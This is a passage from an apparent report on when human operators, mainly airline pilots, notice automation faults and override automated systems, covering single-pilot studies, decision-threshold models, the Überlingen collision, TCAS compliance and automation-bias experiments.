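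People also crash aircraft that have nothing wrong with them, sometimes on purpose, and better flying skill does not reduce the risk of deliberate crashes. A China Eastern Boeing 737-800 dived into a mountain in 2022, killing all 132 people aboard. In May 2026 the NTSB released data from its flight recorder. CNA's *US report into China Eastern crash suggests fuel cut, cockpit struggle* quotes safety experts who think someone deliberately cut the fuel to both engines, and one who sees signs of a struggle in the control wheel's back-and-forth movement. The Chinese authorities have not published a final report, so the cause is not yet established. The same article lists the 2015 Germanwings crash in the French Alps among earlier pilot suicides.

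More ordinary errors can also get past a second pilot. On 3 May 2026 a United Airlines Boeing 767 approached Newark too low and too slow, crossed a motorway 19 feet above the ground and struck a light pole, damaging a lorry and slightly injuring its driver. All 231 people aboard were unhurt. NPR's *NTSB says United jet was too slow and too low in Newark* (2026) describes the preliminary findings. The first officer remembered telling the captain that he was slow, and then that he was still slow and a little low. The captain heard a warning about airspeed but felt the aircraft was in a safe position to land, and carried on.

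### Two pilots, one resting, or one alone

Researchers can't remove pilots from passenger flights to count the resulting crashes, so NASA and the FAA varied the number of pilots in a simulator and gave them problems to handle. Eighteen two-pilot crews from five airlines spent two days flying a Boeing 737-800 simulator on flights from Denver to Albuquerque. Some flew as a normal pair. In the "reduced crew" arrangement, one pilot rested out of sight and hearing of the cockpit and came back after a failure. In the third arrangement, one pilot flew alone.

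Each crew flew two normal scenarios and six with failures, including an engine fuel leak, a hydraulic leak, unreliable airspeed readings and a runaway rudder trim, which pushes the nose steadily to one side. The researchers chose failures that differed in whether an alert appeared immediately and whether the autopilot remained available. The cockpit had no new equipment to help a pilot working alone.

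*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, gives the fullest published results for a single failure. The shaft driving the left generator sheared in cruise, and the other generator could not power everything. To save power, the aircraft switched off equipment, including the units that keep the cabin pressurised, at unpredictable moments and with no indication of why. The pilots had to keep resetting those units. They also had to find the right checklist among several plausible ones, because only that one disconnected the damaged drive, preventing further damage and possibly a fire.

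| Result of the drive shaft failure | Two pilots | Reduced crew | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right checklist first | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Completed it before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Landed safely | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

None of the three lone pilots who lost cabin pressure put on an oxygen mask. One lone pilot was so busy flying, talking to controllers and dealing with the failures that he ran no checklist. Two of the six pairs also never completed the right checklist. With so few crews, the differences are only suggestive. If crew size had no effect on who picked the right checklist first, a gap this large in the pairs' favour would still occur by chance about 18 percent of the time.

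*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises NASA's overall report, which found that across the six failures, pairs used checklists more accurately and held the flight path better than pilots flying alone. Pilots flying alone with a failure had a significantly higher workload and dropped tasks to cope. Pilots rated flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing had failed. Their ratings deserve some weight because they had just flown alone, but pilots also have an interest in cockpits that need two pilots.

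Every pilot flying alone landed safely, so the experiment could not measure how many accidents a second pilot prevents. If the other failures had six solo runs each, as the drive shaft failure did, there were 36 solo landings with a failure and no crashes. That is compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from zero to about 8 percent. Kramer and colleagues instead based their conclusion that flying alone was not acceptable on workload, errors and the pilots' own judgement of safety. The experiment also compared one pilot with two in a cockpit designed for two, so it tells us little about how people compare with better automation.

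### The dispute over one pilot in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a limited version of this change to EASA. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly the cruise while the other slept, and both would be at the controls for the busier phases. EASA commissioned a Dutch-led group to assess whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody could currently show that it was.

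The pilot left in charge may fall ill. In a simulation study the report cites, another crew member took 90 seconds on average to notice, and the researchers found no sensor that could detect the problem as reliably as a person. A colleague can see the pilot sweating or making odd inputs and ask what is wrong. Software that looks for illogical inputs is of little use in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not need to touch anything for a long time.

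A lone pilot would also have no one to check a decision. If something failed, the pilot could wake the other, but grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the project's experiments found it unrealistic to wait out a fixed recovery period during an emergency, particularly when the captain was the one waking up. The experiments did not show that grogginess harmed the crews' performance after an interrupted rest, but they involved few participants. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in during the other's rest, which lasted up to 150 minutes in the researchers' plans, while healthy pilots need a toilet break after just over two hours on average.

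"Not demonstrated" is a weaker finding than "unsafe". Rutten and colleagues say repeatedly that the manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so nobody could estimate how well they would work. Their report also shows that current flights do not always have two alert pilots, because European rules let one pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, followed by 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies.

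EASA has accepted the conclusion for current cockpit designs. It plans to focus its rulemaking on new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, and to gather evidence there before it considers anything else. It leaves open a longer-term move to a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots for drowsiness or incapacitation.

Manufacturers argue that high levels of automation already make long periods with one pilot feasible, and that new systems and training can cover what existing automation does not. The 2022 paper *Single-pilot airline operations* says that most major manufacturers were working on single-pilot aircraft. After the EASA study, AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research. The benefit to airlines is less clear. Rutten and colleagues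 expected few of the airlines' costs to fall unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and found no sign of a plan to allow that.

Pilot unions welcomed the result. ALPA's president had already called flying with fewer pilots "insane", and the union campaigns under the slogan "Safety Starts with Two". The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, said the idea had stalled for the time being, according to FLYER. A union statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* described the study as "not a final verdict" but a reminder not to trade safety for commercial convenience. Both sides have money or jobs at stake, and neither has a count of the accidents that a second pilot prevents. The lack of a count currently favours the unions, because under EASA's standard manufacturers must prove that their replacement for the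 second pilot is at least as safe.

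## When should an operator override an automated system?

A pilot who sees the autopilot begin an unexpected turn needs to judge how likely the automation is to be wrong this time, and how much harm could come from stopping a correct turn or allowing a wrong one. Comparing the accidents that crews prevent with those they cause can help a regulator decide whether to keep pilots aboard, but it doesn't help the pilot make this decision.

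### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the chance that the automation is wrong, given everything the operator can see. Leaving a wrong action alone causes a loss *L*. Overriding a right action causes a loss *K*, such as the fuel and time used on a needless detour. In this simple version, overriding a wrong action or leaving a right one alone causes no loss.

An operator who leaves the automation alone loses *p* × *L* on average, and one who overrides it loses (1 − *p*) × *K*. Overriding is better when

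*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *K*, which rearranges to *p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*).

If overriding correct automation is as bad as leaving an error alone, the operator should override only when the chance of an error is above 50 percent. If leaving an error alone is 99 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1 percent, so an operator can be right to override automation that is almost certainly working correctly.

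Suppose the automation errs once in 10,000 cases, and an operator suspects 95 percent of its errors and 1 percent of its correct actions. In a million cases, the automation makes 100 errors, and she suspects 95 of them. She also suspects 9,999 of the 999,900 correct actions. About one in 106 of her suspicions (95 of 10,094) is therefore right. Whether she should act on them depends on how the loss from letting an error stand compares with the loss from overriding a correct action.

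| Per million cases | *L* is 1,000 times *K* | *L* is 20 times *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for overriding | 0.1 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Total loss if she never overrides | 100,000 *K* | 2,000 *K* |
| Total loss if she overrides on every suspicion | 14,999 *K* | 10,099 *K* |

Acting on every suspicion reduces losses only when *L* is more than about 105 times *K*. It cuts them by 85 percent when *L* is 1,000 times *K*, but makes them five times as large when *L* is 20 times *K*. In both cases, a manager who looked only at the operator's record would see 105 needless overrides for every useful one, and might tell her to stop when she ought to continue.

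Operators can often take a third option and look again. Suppose the operator has a second, independent check that flags 90 percent of errors and 1 percent of correct actions. Of her 10,094 suspicions, it would flag about 86 real errors and 100 correct actions. When the check flags an action she suspects, her chance of being right rises from under 1 percent to 46 percent, well above either threshold. A quick look at another instrument can help far more than a better-calibrated hunch, if there is time and the second instrument doesn't share the first one's fault.

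Pilots don't calculate these fractions in flight, and people often misjudge *p*. The rule is more useful to people who write procedures, because it shows which facts should make pilots quicker or slower to intervene.

### Choosing a person or a machine in advance

Designers have to decide in advance whether a person or the machine will respond to failures. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed comparing the expected value of assigning the job to each. This requires the prior probability of a failure, the miss and false-alarm rates of the person and the machine, and the benefits of right decisions and harms of wrong ones.

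Let *f* be the probability of a failure, *M* the loss from missing one rather than catching it, and *A* the loss from a false alarm rather than correctly doing nothing. With those terms, the person is the better choice when

*f* × *M* × (machine's miss rate − person's miss rate) > (1 − *f*) × *A* × (person's false-alarm rate − machine's false-alarm rate).

The left side is the harm the person avoids by missing fewer failures, and the right side is the harm from the person's extra false alarms. The operator in the example misses 5 percent of failures and raises false alarms in 1 percent of normal cases. Suppose the machine misses 10 percent of failures but raises false alarms in only 0.1 percent of normal cases. If one case in 100 is a failure, the operator is the better choice when a miss does more than about 18 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one case in 10,000 is a failure, a miss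 has to do about 1,800 times as much harm. As failures become rarer, the advantage shifts to whichever of the two raises fewer false alarms.

If either the person or the machine has lower rates of both misses and false alarms, the choice doesn't depend on how harmful each kind of error is. Otherwise the designer needs numbers that are hard to get, and for airline flying nobody has published even the share of autopilot faults that pilots catch. The comparison also assumes that either the person or the machine does the whole job. A pilot and the autopilot they are watching have their own combined miss and false-alarm rates, which may be worse than the pilot's rates when working alone. Expected value also treats one accident with 200 deaths as equal to 200 accidents with one death each, which a regulator may not accept. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria.

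### Taking over has a cost and can fail

The threshold rule doesn't account for the attention an override takes away from other tasks, or for the chance that the override fails because the pilot acts too late or selects the wrong mode.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) derives a rule that accounts for both problems. In its model, either a person or a computer controls a machine, never both at once. Suppose trying to take over carries a penalty *S* and works with probability *q*. If the attempt fails, the computer stays in control. The attempt is worth making only if the benefit of human control, multiplied by *q*, is greater than *S*.

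Adding this to the threshold rule gives

*p* > (*K* + *S* / *q*) / (*K* + *L*).

The operator discussed earlier has suspicions that are right 0.94 percent of the time, and *L* is 1,000 times *K*. If a takeover attempt carries a loss of five times *K* and she succeeds in 90 percent of attempts, the threshold is 0.65 percent and she should still override. If she succeeds in only half, the threshold rises to 1.1 percent and she should not, even though her judgement about the automation is just as good.

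Banik and Hovakimyan say that an alert operator should step in for a smaller advantage than a tired operator would need. Waiting can still be the wrong choice for a tired pilot, because in a fast emergency it lowers *q* further. Their model also understates the harm a failed intervention can do. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot and then loses control has made things worse than if nobody had intervened, so *S* should include the expected loss from that outcome.

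They tested the rule on holding a small drone at a set altitude, where it did better than leaving either the person or the computer in control throughout. They did not measure *q* in real operators. In their model, *q* also combines whether the person tries to take over with whether the attempt succeeds, which designers would want to separate.

### When a doubt carries information

A suspicion is only worth acting on if it reflects something about the case. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic 1954 example, a formula uses facts such as a professor's age and academic subject to predict a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. His doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would override the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs and a broken leg will almost certainly keep him from going.

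Meehl thought clinicians were too ready to find exceptions to formulas, and researchers can test that view with records of overrides in courts and hospitals. But his example shows that a good reason to override a system is information it lacks. The Qantas crew who refused to transfer fuel had such a reason, because the recommended procedure did not account for the damage to their aircraft. A pilot with a vague feeling that the autopilot is late starting its descent may have no information that the flight management computer lacks.

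The operator's errors also need to differ from the machine's. Suppose half of the automation's errors come from a faulty sensor that also feeds the operator's display. She still suspects 95 percent of the other errors but none of the sensor errors, so her overall detection rate falls to 47.5 percent, while her false alarms stay the same. Only about one in 212 of her suspicions is now right, so *L* has to be about 210 times *K* before acting on them is worthwhile. If designers tested her only on faults that her display showed clearly, they would overestimate her value as a backup by a factor of two.

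People can make this worse by treating shared evidence as if it were independent, a mistake known as correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mistake in someone who combines their own information with an AI system's recommendation. It defines the overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows.

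Counting the same evidence twice can stop an operator from overriding when she should. If she and the automation read the same gauge, and its reading moves the odds that the automated action is right from even to 9 to 1, the odds are still 9 to 1 after both have read it. The probability that the action is wrong, *p*, is then 10 percent. If she treats the automation's agreement as independent evidence, she multiplies 9 by 9 and gets odds of 81 to 1, so she thinks *p* is 1.2 percent. With *L* at 20 times *K*, the threshold for overriding is 4.8 percent, so she leaves the action alone when she should override it.

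A perfectly rational person can't do worse on average by receiving more information, since it is always possible to ignore it. Amin and colleagues show that this stops being true under correlation neglect. The AI's advice helps by whatever it adds to the person's knowledge, and hurts to the extent that the person combines the two badly. The result depends on how much they overlap:

- With low overlap, even people who combine the evidence badly gain from the advice. As the AI improves, the best arrangement changes from a person with AI advice to the AI alone.
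- With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse, so it is better to withhold its advice. A better AI makes the combination worthwhile, and a better one still should decide alone.
- With high overlap, giving people the advice is never the best option. The person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace them.

The AI eventually wins in all three cases, but only because, in the model, the AI improves while people remain equally bad at combining the evidence. This theoretical result concerns one particular mistake and doesn't measure how often operators make it. It does suggest giving a human monitor different evidence from the machine's, such as the view out the window or a separate sensor, rather than a second copy of the same display.

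### When there are two seconds to decide

All of this assumes the operator has time to think. Inagaki examined engine failure during takeoff, when there is almost no time. Before each takeoff, the crew work out a decision speed, V1, based on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. They should stop if an engine fails below V1, but if it fails at or above that speed, they should take off and then return to land.

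The rule is simple, but pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin closing the throttles. At 150 knots an aircraft covers about 77 metres every second, so stopping can change from the right choice to the wrong one before the pilot acts.

Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. In the model, the engine alert may be false. The pilot may also misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, or may hesitate, unable to tell whether the alert is genuine. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which vary with the situation. Inagaki compared the expected losses after an alert and showed that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 and the pilot might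 hesitate. Between those points, the answer depends on the circumstances.

This fits the threshold rule once time is included. At low speed, an unnecessary stop causes little more than a delay, so the pilot can err on the side of stopping. Near V1, waiting for better evidence amounts to deciding to continue.

Part of the difficulty is the wording of the alert. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes choose the wrong one. Inagaki found that keeping the pilot in authority throughout would require a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" directly. In experiments with two colleagues, though, the better display alone led to less accurate decisions than switching authority between pilot and computer.

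His proof holds under the model's assumptions, and the conclusion would change if the computer were poor at telling a failed engine from a burst tyre. Other laboratory studies he reviews had mixed results. In one, people performed better when they chose when to hand a task to the automation, but in another, having the computer choose worked better when the workload could change suddenly. To explain why the computer's choice might work better, Inagaki quotes William Rouse, an early researcher in the field, who said that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help.

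### Überlingen

Collision avoidance is an unusual case because aviation rules now require pilots to follow the automated system even when a human controller disagrees. An accident on the night of 1 July 2002 led to that rule.

A Boeing 757 freighter was flying from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona. They approached each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. The Swiss controller responsible for them noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision avoidance system TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

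The Boeing crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev crew kept descending. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS issued a command for them to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev and two pilots on the Boeing. Nobody survived, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators.

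When two aircraft both carry TCAS, their units exchange signals and choose opposite directions, as the accident summary *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* explains. The alerts directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Either instruction the Tupolev crew received could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but they descended while the Boeing was descending too.

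The controller did not know that TCAS had already instructed the Boeing's pilots to descend. The Tupolev's pilots may have thought his instruction reflected something TCAS had not taken into account. A person who overrides automation on someone else's advice needs to know whether that adviser has seen what the automation is doing.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found ambiguity in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules on how pilots should respond to collision alerts. National regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the rules of ICAO, the UN body for aviation, differently. The investigators' broadest criticism was of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, which accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

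ICAO now explicitly requires pilots to follow a collision-avoidance alert even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre against it. In *Resolution advisories* (2025), the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL also states that pilots must respond immediately, whatever air traffic control has told them. Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

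The threshold rule supports this. Following an unnecessary alert usually changes the aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet and gives the controller some extra work, while rejecting a correct one may cause a collision. Pilots also have only seconds to respond, and they can't see what TCAS has told the other crew. Inagaki wrote that pilots could disregard an alert when they were certain it was wrong, but under the present rule certainty is not enough unless following the alert would be dangerous.

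### How well pilots follow collision alerts

The European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL measured how often pilots follow TCAS, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an early account of the work, reports one alert for every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

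The standard assumption is that a pilot begins responding to an alert within five seconds. The researchers first checked whether the aircraft had reached the required rate of climb or descent eight seconds after the alert. By that measure, pilots followed only 38 percent of alerts and flew in the opposite direction after 34 percent.

The test behind the second figure, which looks alarming after Überlingen, was too strict. If an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute when TCAS tells the crew to descend at 1,500, they have five seconds to react, and a normal manoeuvre then takes about six more to reverse the climb. A pilot who did everything correctly would therefore fail the test at eight seconds. For a later edition, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, added a second method that allowed for reaction time, the aircraft's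 motion and errors in the radar data.

| Response after eight seconds | Fixed test | Allowing for reaction and motion |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38 percent | 55 percent |
| Right direction but too weak | 24 percent, including no response | 31 percent |
| No response | Included above | 9 percent |
| Opposite direction | 34 percent | 1 percent |
| Excessive | 4 percent | 4 percent |

Under the fairer method, pilots rarely maneuver in the direction opposite to the alert, as the Tupolev crew did. Most failures are responses that are too slow or too gentle, which don't count as overrides. Pilots either did not respond or went the opposite way in about 10 percent of alerts, which is a rough estimate of the override rate. Some of those pilots may have been late rather than unwilling. Radar doesn't record intent, and the researchers did not investigate the pilots' reasons.

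About two-thirds of the TCAS alerts told pilots to level off. TCAS projects the current paths of both aircraft, so it can predict a collision between two that are due to level off 1,000 feet apart. Pilots know the altitude where they plan to stop, which is probably one reason many apparently wait until they reach it instead of following the alert immediately. They have information that TCAS lacks, but they don't know whether the other crew will level off too. IATA, the airlines' trade body, recommends preventing many of these alerts by slowing the climb or descent to 1,500 feet a minute in the last 1,000 feet, when this is safe and practical.

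That explanation doesn't cover alerts telling pilots to climb or descend. Pilots fully complied with at most about a third of these under either method. In close encounters, the average vertical gap between aircraft was about 460 feet in the seven cases where pilots followed such an alert. It was about 280 feet in the 26 cases where pilots did not respond, and in one of those the gap was 24 feet. This is weak evidence of how much compliance helps, because the cases are few and nobody knows how large the gaps would have been without the alerts.

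Airline pilots did better than business-jet pilots, following 59 percent of alerts compared with 40 percent. Some crews could not have followed an alert because TCAS was in a mode that shows other traffic but gives no instructions. This was the case on 0.6 percent of airline flights in a two-week sample. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected the wrong mode by mistake and had not decided to reject the system's advice.

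Training seems to help pilots comply with collision-avoidance alerts. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots complied for 96.6 percent of an alert's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68 percent of test runs. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Making the aircraft respond automatically increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced the time in compliance when the alert called for a climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

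### When to disconnect or step down

Pilots have the opposite default with the autopilot. In its training manuals, Boeing tells crews to reduce the level of automation when it does not perform as expected, and to fly manually if necessary. Airbus teaches pilots to use the appropriate level of automation, know which modes are active, and take action if things do not go as expected. The FAA's 2022 guidance similarly focuses on whether the aircraft is following the path the pilots intend.

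All three tell pilots to act on a mismatch between what they expected and what they see. This is a good trigger because pilots know what they intended, while the autopilot has only what they entered. Inagaki describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg after its crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, so the plane descended at 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times the intended rate at a typical approach speed. The crew needed to override the autopilot even though it was doing what they had selected. Pilots who see such a mismatch don't need to know whether they or the autopilot caused it before stepping in.

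A pilot then has to choose between disconnecting the autopilot and switching to a simpler mode. In the FAA's examples described earlier, the pilot disconnects when the aircraft rolls the wrong way but only changes mode when it drifts off its descent path. Changing mode takes less attention than flying by hand, but it takes time and relies on the same autopilot. Disconnecting works against more kinds of fault but gives the pilot more to do. It makes sense to change mode when the problem is slow and the pilot understands it, and to disconnect when the aircraft is moving dangerously or the pilot can't explain what it is doing.

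Pilots also need to complete an override by cancelling the automated mode they are working against. At Nagoya in 1994, an Airbus A300 pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. He decided to land anyway and pushed the nose down without properly cancelling the mode. The autopilot responded as it would to a disturbance, applying more force to climb. He pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

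In the FAA's *Recommendation 16-10* (2016), an advisory committee found that some airlines' policies were vague and left the choice of automation to the crew. It recommended procedures specific to each aircraft type, including how to divide the work during malfunctions that have no checklist. It also wanted both pilots to know the current and intended flight path at all times and to be capable of flying it by hand. Pilots who lose track of the intended path cannot tell when the aircraft has left it, so they do not know to correct it.

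## Why do people fail to notice that they should step in?

Before pilots can decide whether to override an autopilot, they have to notice that something is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people to watch for rare faults, which they do poorly. Her paper was mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She pointed out that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Operators must also check a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than they do.

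Bainbridge relied on experiments from the 1940s in which Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. She concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, and that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". Her conclusion goes further than Mackworth's results, because his observers still caught most of the jumps. They missed about 15 percent in the first half-hour and a little over 25 percent after that. However, the jumps came every few minutes, and a pilot may wait years for a serious autopilot fault.

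Her remedy was an audible automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer works faster and weighs more variables than operators can, they can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This is less of a problem for pilots, who can compare the aircraft's path with the one they intended.

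Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and to monitor for unusual movements in whatever they controlled.

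### Three ways to miss a fault

Suppose an autopilot should level off at 10,000 feet but keeps climbing. A complacent pilot doesn't look at the altimeter, because the autopilot has always levelled off before. A pilot with automation bias sees the altimeter pass 10,000 feet but trusts a display that shows the level-off mode as active. A pilot who is out of the loop reads the altimeter correctly but has forgotten which altitude the controller assigned, so the number doesn't look wrong.

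Complacency and automation bias overlap when someone follows advice without checking it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two experiments in which people ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants followed it in one experiment and 75 percent in the other. Most of those who followed it had skipped at least one of the readings that would have exposed the error.

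Some people fail to step in even after looking at the right gauge. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people discount evidence that contradicts the automation, while others look at it without taking it in. Telling these operators to check more often will not help.

### Complacency and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three computer tasks to do at once. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in two tanks, while the automation monitored four gauges and corrected most faults. If it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to spot the displaced pointer and press a key. The researchers warned all participants that the automation was not completely reliable.

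Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For half the participants, the automation's reliability was constant, at 14 faults caught per block for some and nine for the others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next.

People whose automation alternated in reliability were soon catching over 80 percent of the faults it missed, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey gives the averages as 82 and 33 percent. Whether the automation missed two faults per block or seven made no significant difference within the constant group. The researchers suggested that people form an early opinion of a device and stop revising it if the device behaves consistently. When the automation stopped working for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still didn't catch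 up.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind, with 40 people in all. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So the participants could do the monitoring, but when they had other tasks, they gave most of their attention to the tasks that always required them to act.

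Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault does not prove complacency, because a person with several things to watch should look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that people looked less often than an ideal observer would. Most of the early experiments counted missed faults and did not measure where people looked.

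Later work broadly repeated the result. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes an experiment in which people caught 70 percent of engine faults when they did the monitoring themselves but under 40 percent when they supervised automation. Pilots supervising the automation caught fewer than 60 percent. In another experiment by the same group, people caught fewer failures as the automation became more reliable, which the 1992 experiment had not found.

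### Silence and false advice

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft and compared those who had an aid that told them when to act with those who didn't. The task involved 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on a map. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

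Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
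| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students still did better overall with the aid. If people kept responding in the same way and every error mattered equally, the aid would be worth having as long as it was silent or wrong on fewer than about one event in five. But the students would have been safer without it if the 12 events included the only ones that could cause a crash.

Too much trust in the aid can't be the whole explanation, because students underestimated its reliability and still missed the events it did not announce. They guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. The aid doesn't seem to have freed much attention for other work either, since their steering was no better.

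Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in a simulator. The pilots missed about 55 percent of the automation failures that triggered no alert. When the automation falsely indicated an engine fire, virtually every pilot shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments looked normal. Many later remembered additional signs of fire that had not been present.

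Shutting down the engine may still have been reasonable, because ignoring a real fire can be far worse than losing one of two good engines. But checking the other instruments takes only seconds. Making pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

In a later laboratory experiment by Skitka and colleagues, pairs of students missed about as many events as students working alone. Teaching people about automation bias made them follow false advice less often, but did not reduce how often they missed events that the aid failed to report.

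### Losing track of the situation

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what people know about a task that a computer is doing for them. Participants made route decisions for a car journey, alone or with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. At the highest level of help, the system made the decisions. Then the system failed, and the participants had to decide alone.

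People who had been relying on full automation were slower to make their first decision after the system failed. They could report the facts on the screen about as well as people who had worked manually, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive work. The participants knew that the system had failed, so their delay in deciding is only indirect evidence about noticing a failure.

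Bainbridge's explanation is that people can miss a problem when they have no prediction to compare with the next reading. Operators who are in control keep a running set of predictions and decisions in their heads, such as which reading should change next and why. Building this takes time, and some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

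Automating part of a task can help people understand the situation better. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people controlled a changing simulation at several levels of automation. They understood the situation better when the computer chose between the options, possibly because they had more time to follow events. They recovered less well from failures when the computer had also been carrying out the actions.

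### The effect of rarity

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

Some of this change is rational for anyone trying to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose a screener misses 16 percent of weapons and wrongly stops 16 percent of harmless bags when half the bags contain weapons. If the share falls to one bag in 100, nearly every bag that looks only slightly suspicious will be harmless. In the standard statistical model of detection, the screener would then make the fewest errors by demanding much stronger evidence before stopping a bag, even though this means missing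 about 90 percent of the weapons. But if missing a weapon is 99 times as bad as stopping a harmless bag, the screener should require no more evidence than before.

Rarity also makes people stop searching sooner. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the tendency to miss rare targets more often largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, so some of the original misses were probably hasty key presses. In later experiments with more realistic luggage images, people still missed rare targets more often when they could make corrections.

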